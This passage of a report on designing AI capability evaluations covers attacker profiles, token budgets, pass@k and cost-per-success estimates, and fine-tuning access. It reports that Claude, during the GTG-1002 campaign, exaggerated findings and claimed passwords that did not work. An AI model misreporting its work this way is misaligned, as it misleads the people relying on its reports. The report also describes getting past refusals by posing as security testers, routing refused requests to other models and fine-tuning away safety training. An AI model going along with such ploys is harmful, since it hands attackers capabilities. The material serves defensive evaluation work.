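| Attribute | The group | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Tier 3: builds software around models | A public hacking scaffold, plus whatever changes the group could make within its week; no fine-tuning |
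| Subject knowledge | Tier 2: knows the concepts, follows instructions | Participants with introductory security training and no experience of the target's systems; no expert hints in the prompts |
| Organisation | Tier 2: five people, informal leader | Five participants who share notes and can continue one another's sessions |
| Equipment | Tier 3: rented servers and commercial tools | A command line, several servers and standard hacking tools, all inside a sealed practice network |
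| Money | Tier 3: $200,000, with $60,000 for computation | 200 attempts, each with a token budget of 100 million |
| Time | Tier 2: one week | One week, including the time spent on adapting the scaffold |

The token budget caps the text a model may process and produce in one attempt. Zhang lists an April 2026 price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. If every token cost that much, an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost $300, and a criminal group with $60,000 could make 200 attempts, or 10 on each of 20 possible victims. Testers could then report pass@10 (the chance that at least one of 10 attempts succeeds) for a single network, along with the chance of breaking into at least one of the 20, which may be all the criminals need.

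The settings also constrain one another. If each attempt takes five hours, 200 attempts take 1,000 hours, but a week has only 168. The group would have to run at least six attempts at once, and more if it spends the first two days on its scaffold. Testers who ran the attempts one after another would finish only about 33 in the week and leave most of the money unspent.

Zhang suggests that the week should not include the time participants need to learn the test environment, because testers who include it may underestimate attackers who already know their own tools. Zhang also suggests that in a test without participants, the testers can split the task into steps and give the model the results of any steps the attackers could do alone, so that it can't fail at something they would never have asked it to do.

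A completed profile still leaves much to testers' judgement. The money tier runs from $50,000 to $1 million, so if the group again spent 30% on computation, it could afford anything from 50 to 1,000 attempts at the same price. Testers therefore need to state the sum they assumed as well as the tier.

Zhang's examples show how easily people could disagree about the tiers. He describes the criminals' skill as "intermediate", his name for tier 2, but puts them in tier 3. Attackers in tier 2 can run their own copy of a model but can't build software around one, so a tester who put the criminals there might leave out the adapted scaffold. Zhang puts their rented servers in tier 3 for equipment, which covers facilities that attackers control themselves, but his description of tier 1 includes computing that anyone can buy. The graduate student is in tier 2 for skill, despite having used little beyond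 consumer chatbots.

### What people who misused AI actually did

The terrorists in Zhang's data planned their attacks without today's AI models. Anthropic has published more direct evidence about people it caught misusing its model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025.

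The group put much of its elicitation effort into a scaffold, software that split an attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, connected those copies to hacking tools and tracked progress over several days. The tools were overwhelmingly open-source. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators pretended to work for security firms testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

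Anthropic mentions no fine-tuning and gives no figure for tokens or money. On Zhang's scale, GTG-1002 showed tier 3 skill with AI, the same as the small criminal group, even though it had state backing. Testers who prepared for a "well-resourced state actor" might have fine-tuned the model and written their own malware, which would have gone beyond anything Anthropic describes. A test that used a plain chat window would have fallen well short of what GTG-1002 did.

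The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A novice with the same scaffold might have wasted days on these false results. If testers let an expert remove them, they may overestimate what a less knowledgeable attacker could do.

GTG-1002 was not a typical attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. About 80% had used Claude Code, a ready-made scaffold, so a test without one would underestimate even the less skilled of these attackers.

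Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of its variation. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to its scaffold. These results suggest that a test based only on an attacker's general hacking skill could be badly wrong. However, the company chose accounts for which it had enough detail, and it devised the scores itself.

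Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes some attackers who had far fewer people than GTG-1002's campaign would once have required. One French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and got inside at least 14, using publicly available scaffolds. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search around the clock for unknown weaknesses in network equipment, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible weaknesses in a month. The two students resemble the attacker in Magic's policy, although they had colleagues and one had done an internship at a security company.

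The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. An attacker with $500 and a supply of stolen keys could use thousands of dollars' worth of computation, so testers can't set a token budget from the money tier alone. Some users also combined models. One developer set up a platform for life scientists so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. Testers who examine each model separately would miss what an attacker could do by switching between them.

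The biological cases in the same report involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported research. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. One researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on plans for studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only weaker models because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked such work. Another user had Claude draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. These people had training and, in some cases, probable access to laboratories and live viruses, so a test with novices would not represent them.

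All this evidence comes from people Anthropic caught on its own service, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable rather than typical. More careful attackers may have escaped notice. Someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model on a private computer would not appear in the evidence, so the lack of fine-tuning in these hacking cases should not reassure developers of open-weight models.

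### Where a profile can mislead

Zhang treats the six attributes as independent, so an attacker's tier in one doesn't limit its tier in another. Yet he defines money by what it can buy, including staff. A group with $5 million and no programmers can hire some, and Conti spent part of its millions on salaries. Attackers can also buy finished tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

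The matching claim therefore has to cover what attackers could acquire as well as what they have. Let R_a be every bundle of resources that attacker a could reach by hiring, buying or learning in the time available. With c(r) as the best performance from resources r and T as the threshold score, the developer has to show that

c(r) < T for every r in R_a, and for every actor a in A

For a gang with $500,000 and one week, R_a (the set of resource bundles the gang could assemble) may be small, because finding and vetting a good engineer takes longer than a week. If the gang has six months, R_a also includes bundles with two good engineers and less money for computation. A profile that gives the gang low skill and plenty of time would then set the test's effort too low, because it leaves out the skill the gang could hire in that time.

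The model can also raise its user's skill. An attacker who can't write a scaffold can ask a coding model to write one, and several of the people Anthropic caught had Claude build their tools. Testers simulating an unskilled attacker should therefore let the model help with its own scaffold. Otherwise their test would reflect only the skill the attacker had before getting the model.

Past spending may also understate what attackers would spend in future. Terrorist cells that spent $20,000 may have had no good use for another $100,000. If a model could turn $100,000 of computation into a working cyberattack, some of them might try to raise the money. Few expensive operations are on record, and Zhang calls his top money tier a preliminary attempt. Historical costs are more useful for showing that a test budget is implausibly low than for showing that it is high enough.

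The taxonomy also has no attribute for the number of people who fit a profile, or for their access to the model, so a developer has to state both separately.

Zhang wrote the taxonomy as a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University. He assessed it himself against a published checklist for taxonomies, and he reports no trial in which evaluators used it to design a test. A simple trial would give ten evaluators the same written description of an attacker and check whether they chose the same tiers and arrived at similar test settings. The mismatches in his own examples suggest that they would often disagree, though they could at least use the stated figures to see where. If one developer assumes that a criminal group would spend $60,000 on computation and another assumes $300,000, they can look for evidence about criminals' budgets, which they would have no reason to do if both had written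 "moderately resourced".

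## Money: how much computation a test should spend

The criminal group in Zhang's example had $60,000 to spend on computation. AI companies charge for tokens, the short pieces of text (often part of a word) that a model reads and writes. An attacker can spend the money on letting the model work longer on one attempt or on starting more attempts. Testers who want to match the attacker therefore have to choose a token budget for each attempt and a number of attempts.

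### Longer attempts and more attempts

A longer attempt lets the model explore, notice a mistake and try another route. An agent attacking a network might use a million tokens to map the machines and another five million on a weakness that turns out to be useless before finding the one that works. A cap of five million tokens would end the attempt before it got that far. Long attempts also need supporting software, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of its work gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary and the model carries on from there.

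More attempts help because a model's output varies, so a fresh start may avoid an early wrong turn. The earlier formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, needs the success rate p of a single attempt, which testers rarely know. But if they make n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, they can estimate pass@k for any k up to n as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 50%, because half of all the possible sets of ten include the successful attempt. Putting p = 1/20 into the simpler formula gives 40%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. Testers who have made 20 attempts and want to know pass@100 have no choice but to extrapolate, and then they depend heavily on the attempts being independent.

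### What larger budgets bought in hacking tests

Until late 2025, testers had good reason to keep attempts short, because models lost track of their work or got stuck, and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed. AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its collaborator Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, raised its own to 1,000 turns (steps of the model's work). Both older and newer models did better with the larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

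AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds no more than going from 10 to 20 million, but takes five times as many extra tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a threshold.

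The attempts were cheap. AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt under the 50-million cap and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model.

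The same pattern appears in longer attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% (apparently a relative increase), and the gains had not levelled off. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about 16 at 100 million.

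Folkerts and colleagues note that these gains required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", who only had to raise the cap and pay. A test that represents a rich but unskilled attacker should therefore include long attempts. The attacker would still need a basic scaffold and hacking tools, which the testers had supplied, but ready-made versions of both exist.

More computation did not help everywhere. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps. Switching to a better model made more difference than increasing the budget tenfold. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, less than a fifth of what Opus 4.6 managed 18 months later. The gap between models was even larger on Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra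 solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A developer therefore can't test an older model with a bigger budget instead of testing the new one.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports how the budget affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the set was 12 hours as of May, so AISI was probably extrapolating from its fitted curve.

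The budget also affected how fast models seemed to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A developer that gives every new model the same small budget will underestimate both the danger and how fast it is growing.

AISI's explanation is that tasks which take people longer also take models more tokens. It compared the time people took with the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Token use rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that took people twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rule is only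 a very rough guide, because it rises faster than the fitted relationship, under which a one-hour task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that its 32-step company attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a 10-million-token cap, even a thousand runs would not have shown whether a model could finish it with more tokens.

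AISI still uses the small cap of 2.5 million tokens for some purposes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time and stops the best models from solving nearly everything, which would make a horizon impossible to calculate. Within the cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The small cap is reasonable for comparing models but not for representing an attacker, since 2.5 million tokens cost only a few dollars and almost anyone could pay for more.

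### Other subjects, and how to divide a budget

Most of this evidence comes from hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in subjects other than hacking. They raised the budget above the level other testers typically use, then checked whether splitting the same total into ten separate attempts would achieve more.

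| Benchmark | Budget raised from, to (tokens) | Gain in points | Success with one long attempt | Success in at least one of ten short attempts, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
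| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because testers already use large token budgets on them. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the starting budget is 1 million tokens. A claim that extra computation "barely helped" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting budget.

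HealthBench differs in that its starting budget was tiny, yet a budget over 600 times as large added almost nothing. Every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models answer medical questions without tools, so they can't run experiments or test their answers, and more thinking apparently doesn't make up for that. McFadyen and colleagues caution that their scaffold or the AI grader could also have caused the flat result.

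Ten separate attempts raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%, with McFadyen and colleagues counting an answer as a success if it scored above the median. But they chose the best of the ten answers using a scoring guide written by doctors, which a novice asking for medical or biological advice would not have. When they scored the model's first or last answer instead of its best, scores fell more on HealthBench than on other benchmarks, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could do much of the choosing on some benchmarks. Testers could include such a model if the attacker would have access to one.

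Extra tokens also helped more when the model got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly within one attempt added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9.3 points when it did not. An attacker breaking into a server gets this feedback automatically, but someone asking how to grow a virus doesn't. A test that gives the model this feedback on virus questions would therefore overestimate what that person could achieve.

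Short attempts are useful only if each one is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only between 23 and 30 million tokens. Newer models gained less from being restarted, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although that result is based on only twelve problems.

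*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines the same choice for budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, comparing one long attempt with the best of several independent ones. The benefit of independent attempts is easy to calculate. For example, the best of ten equally good attempts will beat an eleventh ten times in eleven. Agents kept improving as they worked longer, but eventually they improved more slowly than they would have through repeated independent attempts. At that point, the money is better spent on starting again. An attacker can divide the money in whichever way works best, so testers should try more than one division before they conclude that a given sum isn't enough.

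### What $1,000 could buy an attacker

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular company's network on each attempt, and an attempt costs $10. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

Reporting a 5% success rate might make a model sound fairly harmless, even though an attacker with $1,000 could make 100 attempts at $10 each and would almost certainly succeed at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that the attacker can recognise a success, and that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the $10 spent.

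Attempts are not independent if the model keeps failing for the same reason. The model's 5% success rate might be an average over 20 practice networks, where it always breaks into one and never into the other 19. An attacker who picks one of the 20 at random then has a 5% chance of success, however many attempts they pay for. The average is also 5% if the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the networks and never on the rest, but then 100 attempts on a randomly chosen network have about a 50% chance of success. Testers should therefore record a success rate for each task, because they can't work out from the average alone what repeated attempts would achieve.

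Some evidence suggests that models get stuck in this way. On three of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, most failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. But these repeats happened within a single attempt, and a fresh start might have broken the pattern.

Real attempts can also build on one another. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress that another model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. An attacker's tenth attempt on a live network could have a much better chance of succeeding than the first. Testers remove this advantage if they reset the practice network after every attempt.

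Recognising success can take time even in hacking, as it did for the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign. Checking 100 attempts at ten minutes each would take an attacker nearly 17 hours. In biology, checking a single protocol might take weeks in a laboratory. An attacker who could generate a thousand protocols for $1,000 might have time to try only two or three of them, so the number of attempts in the test should depend on laboratory time rather than the price of tokens.

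Failed attempts can also put the defenders on alert. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a failure may prompt a company to strengthen its security or close that route permanently. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. With unlimited money, the chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + q − pq)

With p at 5% and q at 10%, this comes to about 34%, and nearly all of it comes from the first 20 attempts, so money spent after that is mostly wasted. But the limit applies only to an attacker who wants one particular victim. An attacker willing to rob any of several hundred similar companies can move on after being shut out, and if the chance is still 5% at each new company, 100 attempts again give about a 99% chance of success.

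Most published tests don't account for the chance that an attacker is detected. AISI's Mythos Preview evaluation didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff watched the network or responded to incidents. RAND argues that hacking tests should include active defenders. Without them, testers can measure how many tokens an attempt uses but have to guess how many attempts an attacker would get.

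### Why a larger test budget can still be too small

A test team usually has more money than a lone attacker, but it has to spread that money over more tasks. Suppose the testers have $10,000, ten times as much as the attacker, and want to cover 80 different hacking tasks. At $10 an attempt, they can make 1,000 attempts, or about 12 per task, while the attacker can make 100 attempts at a single task. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, the testers have a 46% chance of seeing at least one success on it, compared with the attacker's 99%.

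These numbers are plausible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. Five attempts per task are enough to compare the models' averages over the whole set. But if a model has a 5% success rate on a particular task, five attempts have only a 23% chance of producing at least one success.

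Giving all 80 tasks 100 attempts would cost $80,000. A cheaper plan, with a budget of $10,000, would give every task five attempts for $4,000 and spend the remaining $6,000 on 100 attempts at each of six tasks. Those six should be the ones most like the attack the developer is worried about, or ones the model came close to finishing. This plan could still miss a task that looked hopeless after five attempts but that the model would have solved on the fiftieth. But it would let the testers match the attacker's effort on at least a few tasks, while spreading the same money evenly wouldn't match it on any.

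The testers can't avoid the problem by covering only one task, because they don't know which network an attacker will choose, and a single task could be unusually hard or easy for the model. They need to cover many tasks to learn which kinds of attack the model can manage, and to spend enough computation on each to learn whether an attacker with a fixed target could succeed through persistence.

### Cost per success

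Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If the average attempt costs m dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is m/p.

Irregular gives two examples from tests of a leading model. On a challenge involving badly used encryption, the model succeeded 1.7% of the time at an average of $3.81 an attempt, or $224 per success. On another, which required exploiting a publicly known weakness and moving between machines, it succeeded about 4% of the time at $40.18 an attempt, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, and Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved despite the low success rates.

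In the second challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average. The average across all attempts was much higher because failed attempts ran to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success had cost less than $10, stopping all attempts at $10 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240.

Raising the token cap on each attempt first lowers the cost per success, then raises it. With a very low cap, the model rarely finishes, so each success is expensive. A higher cap makes successes more common, but eventually most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges, and AISI suggests setting the budget where the cost per success is lowest, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

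This cap is sensible for an attacker who wants as many victims as possible for the money and doesn't care who they are. It would be too low for many determined attackers, because the cheapest cap for a whole set of tasks may be useless on the one task they care about. Suppose a set has nine easy tasks and one hard one. The model solves each easy task 20% of the time after $10 of computation, and further spending doesn't help. It solves the hard task 20% of the time at $60, and never for less.

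With a cap of $10, one attempt at each of the ten tasks costs $100 and produces 1.8 successes on average, or about $56 per success. With a cap of $60, failures on the easy tasks use up far more money, and the cost per success rises to $255. A tester looking for the dip in cost per success would choose $10 and conclude that the hard task was impossible. An attacker who wanted to get into that network would pay $60 an attempt. With $1,000, the attacker could make 16 attempts and would have a 97% chance of success.

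The risk of detection can also lead an attacker to spend more per attempt than the amount that minimizes the cost per success. Irregular points out that a skilled group attacking a specific, sensitive target may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice. Such a group would rather pay $500 for an attempt with a 40% chance of success than $10 for one with a 5% chance, even though this raises the cost per success from $200 to $1,250. An attacker who expects a ransom of $1 million also has little reason to care about the difference.

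Testers who want to match an attacker need to know where that attacker would stop spending, whereas the dip shows where extra spending stops being efficient. Irregular itself recommends basing the cutoff on the resources of the relevant attackers, allowing somewhat for attackers who have better agents or lower costs than the testers.

### From an attacker's money to test settings

Testers need a realistic token price to calculate how many tokens an attacker's money would buy. The earlier estimate that the criminal group could afford 200 attempts of 100 million tokens priced every token as output. But most of the tokens a model processes in a long task are input, which companies charge less for. Crosley makes this point in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* about an estimate of $12,500 for a single attempt of that size with Mythos Preview. Pricing every token as output gives the maximum cost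 of an attempt, and the likely cost is lower.

Actual bills are often far lower and depend on the model. AISI estimates that an attempt with 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. The group's $60,000 would buy about 700 attempts with Claude, 1,300 with GLM-5.2 or 50,000 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek got less far than the others on AISI's company network. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, costing $168, according to Help Net Security. Engadget reported that its fastest run cost about $50. The median success with the older GPT-6 Astra cost $429. An attacker in the lowest of Zhang's money tiers could afford any of these sums, although AISI had switched off safeguards that would hinder ordinary customers.

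Testers can measure performance at many budgets with one set of attempts. If they cap each attempt at 100 million tokens and record how many the model had used when it solved the task, they can also count how many attempts would have succeeded within 10 million or 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues use this method to plot performance against computation. They note that the low end of the curve shows what poorly funded attackers could do and the high end shows what well-funded ones could do.

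Suppose the curve for a hard task shows a 1% success rate at 10 million tokens and 8% at 50 million, and a million tokens cost $1. A student with $200 could make 20 short attempts, for an 18% chance of at least one success, or four long ones, for a 28% chance. A group with $2,000 could make 200 short attempts, for an 87% chance, or 40 long ones, for a 96% chance. The testers should use the higher figure for each attacker, 28% for the student and 96% for the group, and then adjust for any limit on how many attempts the defenders would allow.

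The curve may slightly underestimate what an attacker could do with a small budget. A model told it has only 10 million tokens might take a more direct route than one told it has 100 million. Testers can check this by running a few attempts with the smaller cap and telling the model about it, which costs little compared with the long attempts they have already run.

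## Technical skill and access to the model: scaffolds and fine-tuning

An attacker with money can run a model for longer or more often, but improving the model takes technical skill, and some techniques also depend on the attacker's access to it. Testers therefore need to know what access an attacker will have before they decide whether to include fine-tuning.

### What each kind of access allows

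| Access | What an attacker can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Write prompts, build scaffolds, repeat attempts, try to trick the model out of refusing | Watch for misuse, ban accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | All of that, and train the model on chosen examples | All of that, and inspect the examples or turn down the job |
| Downloaded weights | Anything the attacker's skill and hardware allow | Nothing about copies people already have |
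| Stolen weights | The same as with downloaded weights | Improve security against the next theft |

As Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*, a developer can't recall weights it has published. OpenAI acknowledged this about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025.

A fine-tuning service gives users of a closed model some of the power they would have with the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes 2024 work in which researchers used OpenAI's service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That model is several generations old, and a company can screen the examples that customers submit. But a developer that sells fine-tuning should either include it in the test or have evidence that the screening works.

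An attacker who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need about 20 of them just to load the model, and would have to know how to spread it across several machines. An attacker who can't do this can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, but the host can watch for misuse and close the account.

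Far fewer people hold stolen weights than downloaded ones. Someone who can break into an AI company's servers can probably run a large model too, so a test that represents thieves should assume much more technical skill than one that represents everyone who can download the weights. This changes if the thief sells or publishes the weights, because less skilled people can then get them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A test of a closed model may therefore need to include attacks that someone could find only with another model's weights.

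A developer can widen access in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives the release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Each stage lets attackers use new techniques, so a test that matched what they could do with the hosted model would be too weak once they could download the weights.

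### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests count a refusal as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on hacking tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a working attack or a demonstration that a weakness was real, including 157 requests that the benchmark rated as lower-risk. One of the five was GPT-6 Astra, which had broken into AISI's Zero Energy network on every completed run. Its score on those requests therefore measures how reliably it refuses and is almost no evidence of how well it can hack.

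Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has the same abilities but almost never refuses. This also avoids a circular argument, because refusal training is itself a safeguard, and a low score caused by refusals can't show that the model is safe without safeguards.

OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying. This version refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

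*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, offers a standard way to measure this gap. The toolkit removes a model's safeguards and compares the result with the original. FAR.AI has applied it to Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. If so, testing a model with its safeguards in place becomes more misleading as models become more capable.

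A test without refusals assumes that the attacker can get a fully obedient model without spending time or money and without any loss of quality. This is nearly true for open-weight models, because anyone who has a copy with the refusals removed has a fully obedient model. Some open-weight models hardly refuse even before this is done. In *CyberDualEval*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM-5.3 refused none.

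Assuming that the model won't refuse is less realistic for an amateur using a closed model. The amateur has to find wording that gets past the refusals, may get worse answers as a result, and may lose the account halfway through. For this attacker, a test without refusals goes beyond the matching standard. OpenAI has used a helpful-only model as an upper estimate of what attackers could achieve by tricking the ordinary model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

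The developer can still account for refusals by testing them separately. Suppose a helpful-only model gets 60% of the way through a harmful task, and amateurs using the ordinary version get 10%. The first figure shows that the model needs safeguards, and the second is some evidence that they work against amateurs. If someone posts a reliable trick for getting past the refusals, the second figure could quickly rise to nearly 60%, while the first would stay the same.

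### What $36 of computation added

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker the abilities the model already shows when it complies. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much further an attacker could get with 8 hours of computation on a single H100 chip (or the equivalent), which cost less than $36. The imagined attacker had to improve the agent using only the agent's own results, without a stronger model or an expert's solutions, because outside information would make it unclear whether the risk came from the model being assessed.

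The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The attacker could practise on 54 puzzles, and the other 36 were reserved for the test. In each puzzle the agent looks for a hidden piece of text, so it gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded.

The attacker could use computation before the attack or during it. Beforehand, they could train the model on its own successful solutions or have it redesign its scaffold. During the attack, they could make more attempts, allow longer ones, or have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. Wei and colleagues call these five options degrees of freedom.

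The options useful to an attacker depend on whether they can start again after a failure. Someone trying to crack a file on their own computer can reset and retry as often as they like. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, so the attacker has to prepare beforehand and succeed within those few tries.

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles with one attempt at each. When it could start again, improvements within the $36 budget raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Rewriting the instructions after a failure worked better than simply trying again, because the agent could use what it had learned. Preparation took a lot of computation, since the attacker had to collect practice tasks and repeatedly test whether the changes helped. On such a small budget, most of the danger was therefore to targets that allowed repeated attempts.

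Fine-tuning helped even with only 33 successful solutions as training data. Too much fine-tuning made the model's answers more alike, which could improve its first attempt at a practice puzzle but made further attempts less useful. Redesigning the scaffold also produced better agents, although results varied a lot between designs. The model that ran the agent also wrote the new designs, so an attacker could get a better scaffold without being able to design one.

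The puzzles were easy and the model is now old, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to current models or real networks. The $36 also doesn't include the work of writing the software that ran these experiments, though Wei and colleagues have published their code. Real attackers could use the outside help that the experiments banned, such as giving the agent a web browser, studying its failures themselves or copying ideas from a stronger model. Wei and colleagues say they explored only a small part of what attackers could change.

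### OpenAI's million-dollar attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to know what someone could turn the larger gpt-oss model into after OpenAI published its weights. Their attacker understands machine learning, can collect data on harmful subjects, and has good software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The attacker can also spend a seven-figure sum on computation but can't train a comparable model from scratch. That last limit is reasonable because an attacker who could do so would have little need for gpt-oss.

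Wallace and colleagues chose their level of effort by describing an attacker, so their study is closer to the matching standard than to a search for the most the model can do, despite "worst-case" in its title. They also used OpenAI's own training methods and private datasets, which such an attacker would not have.

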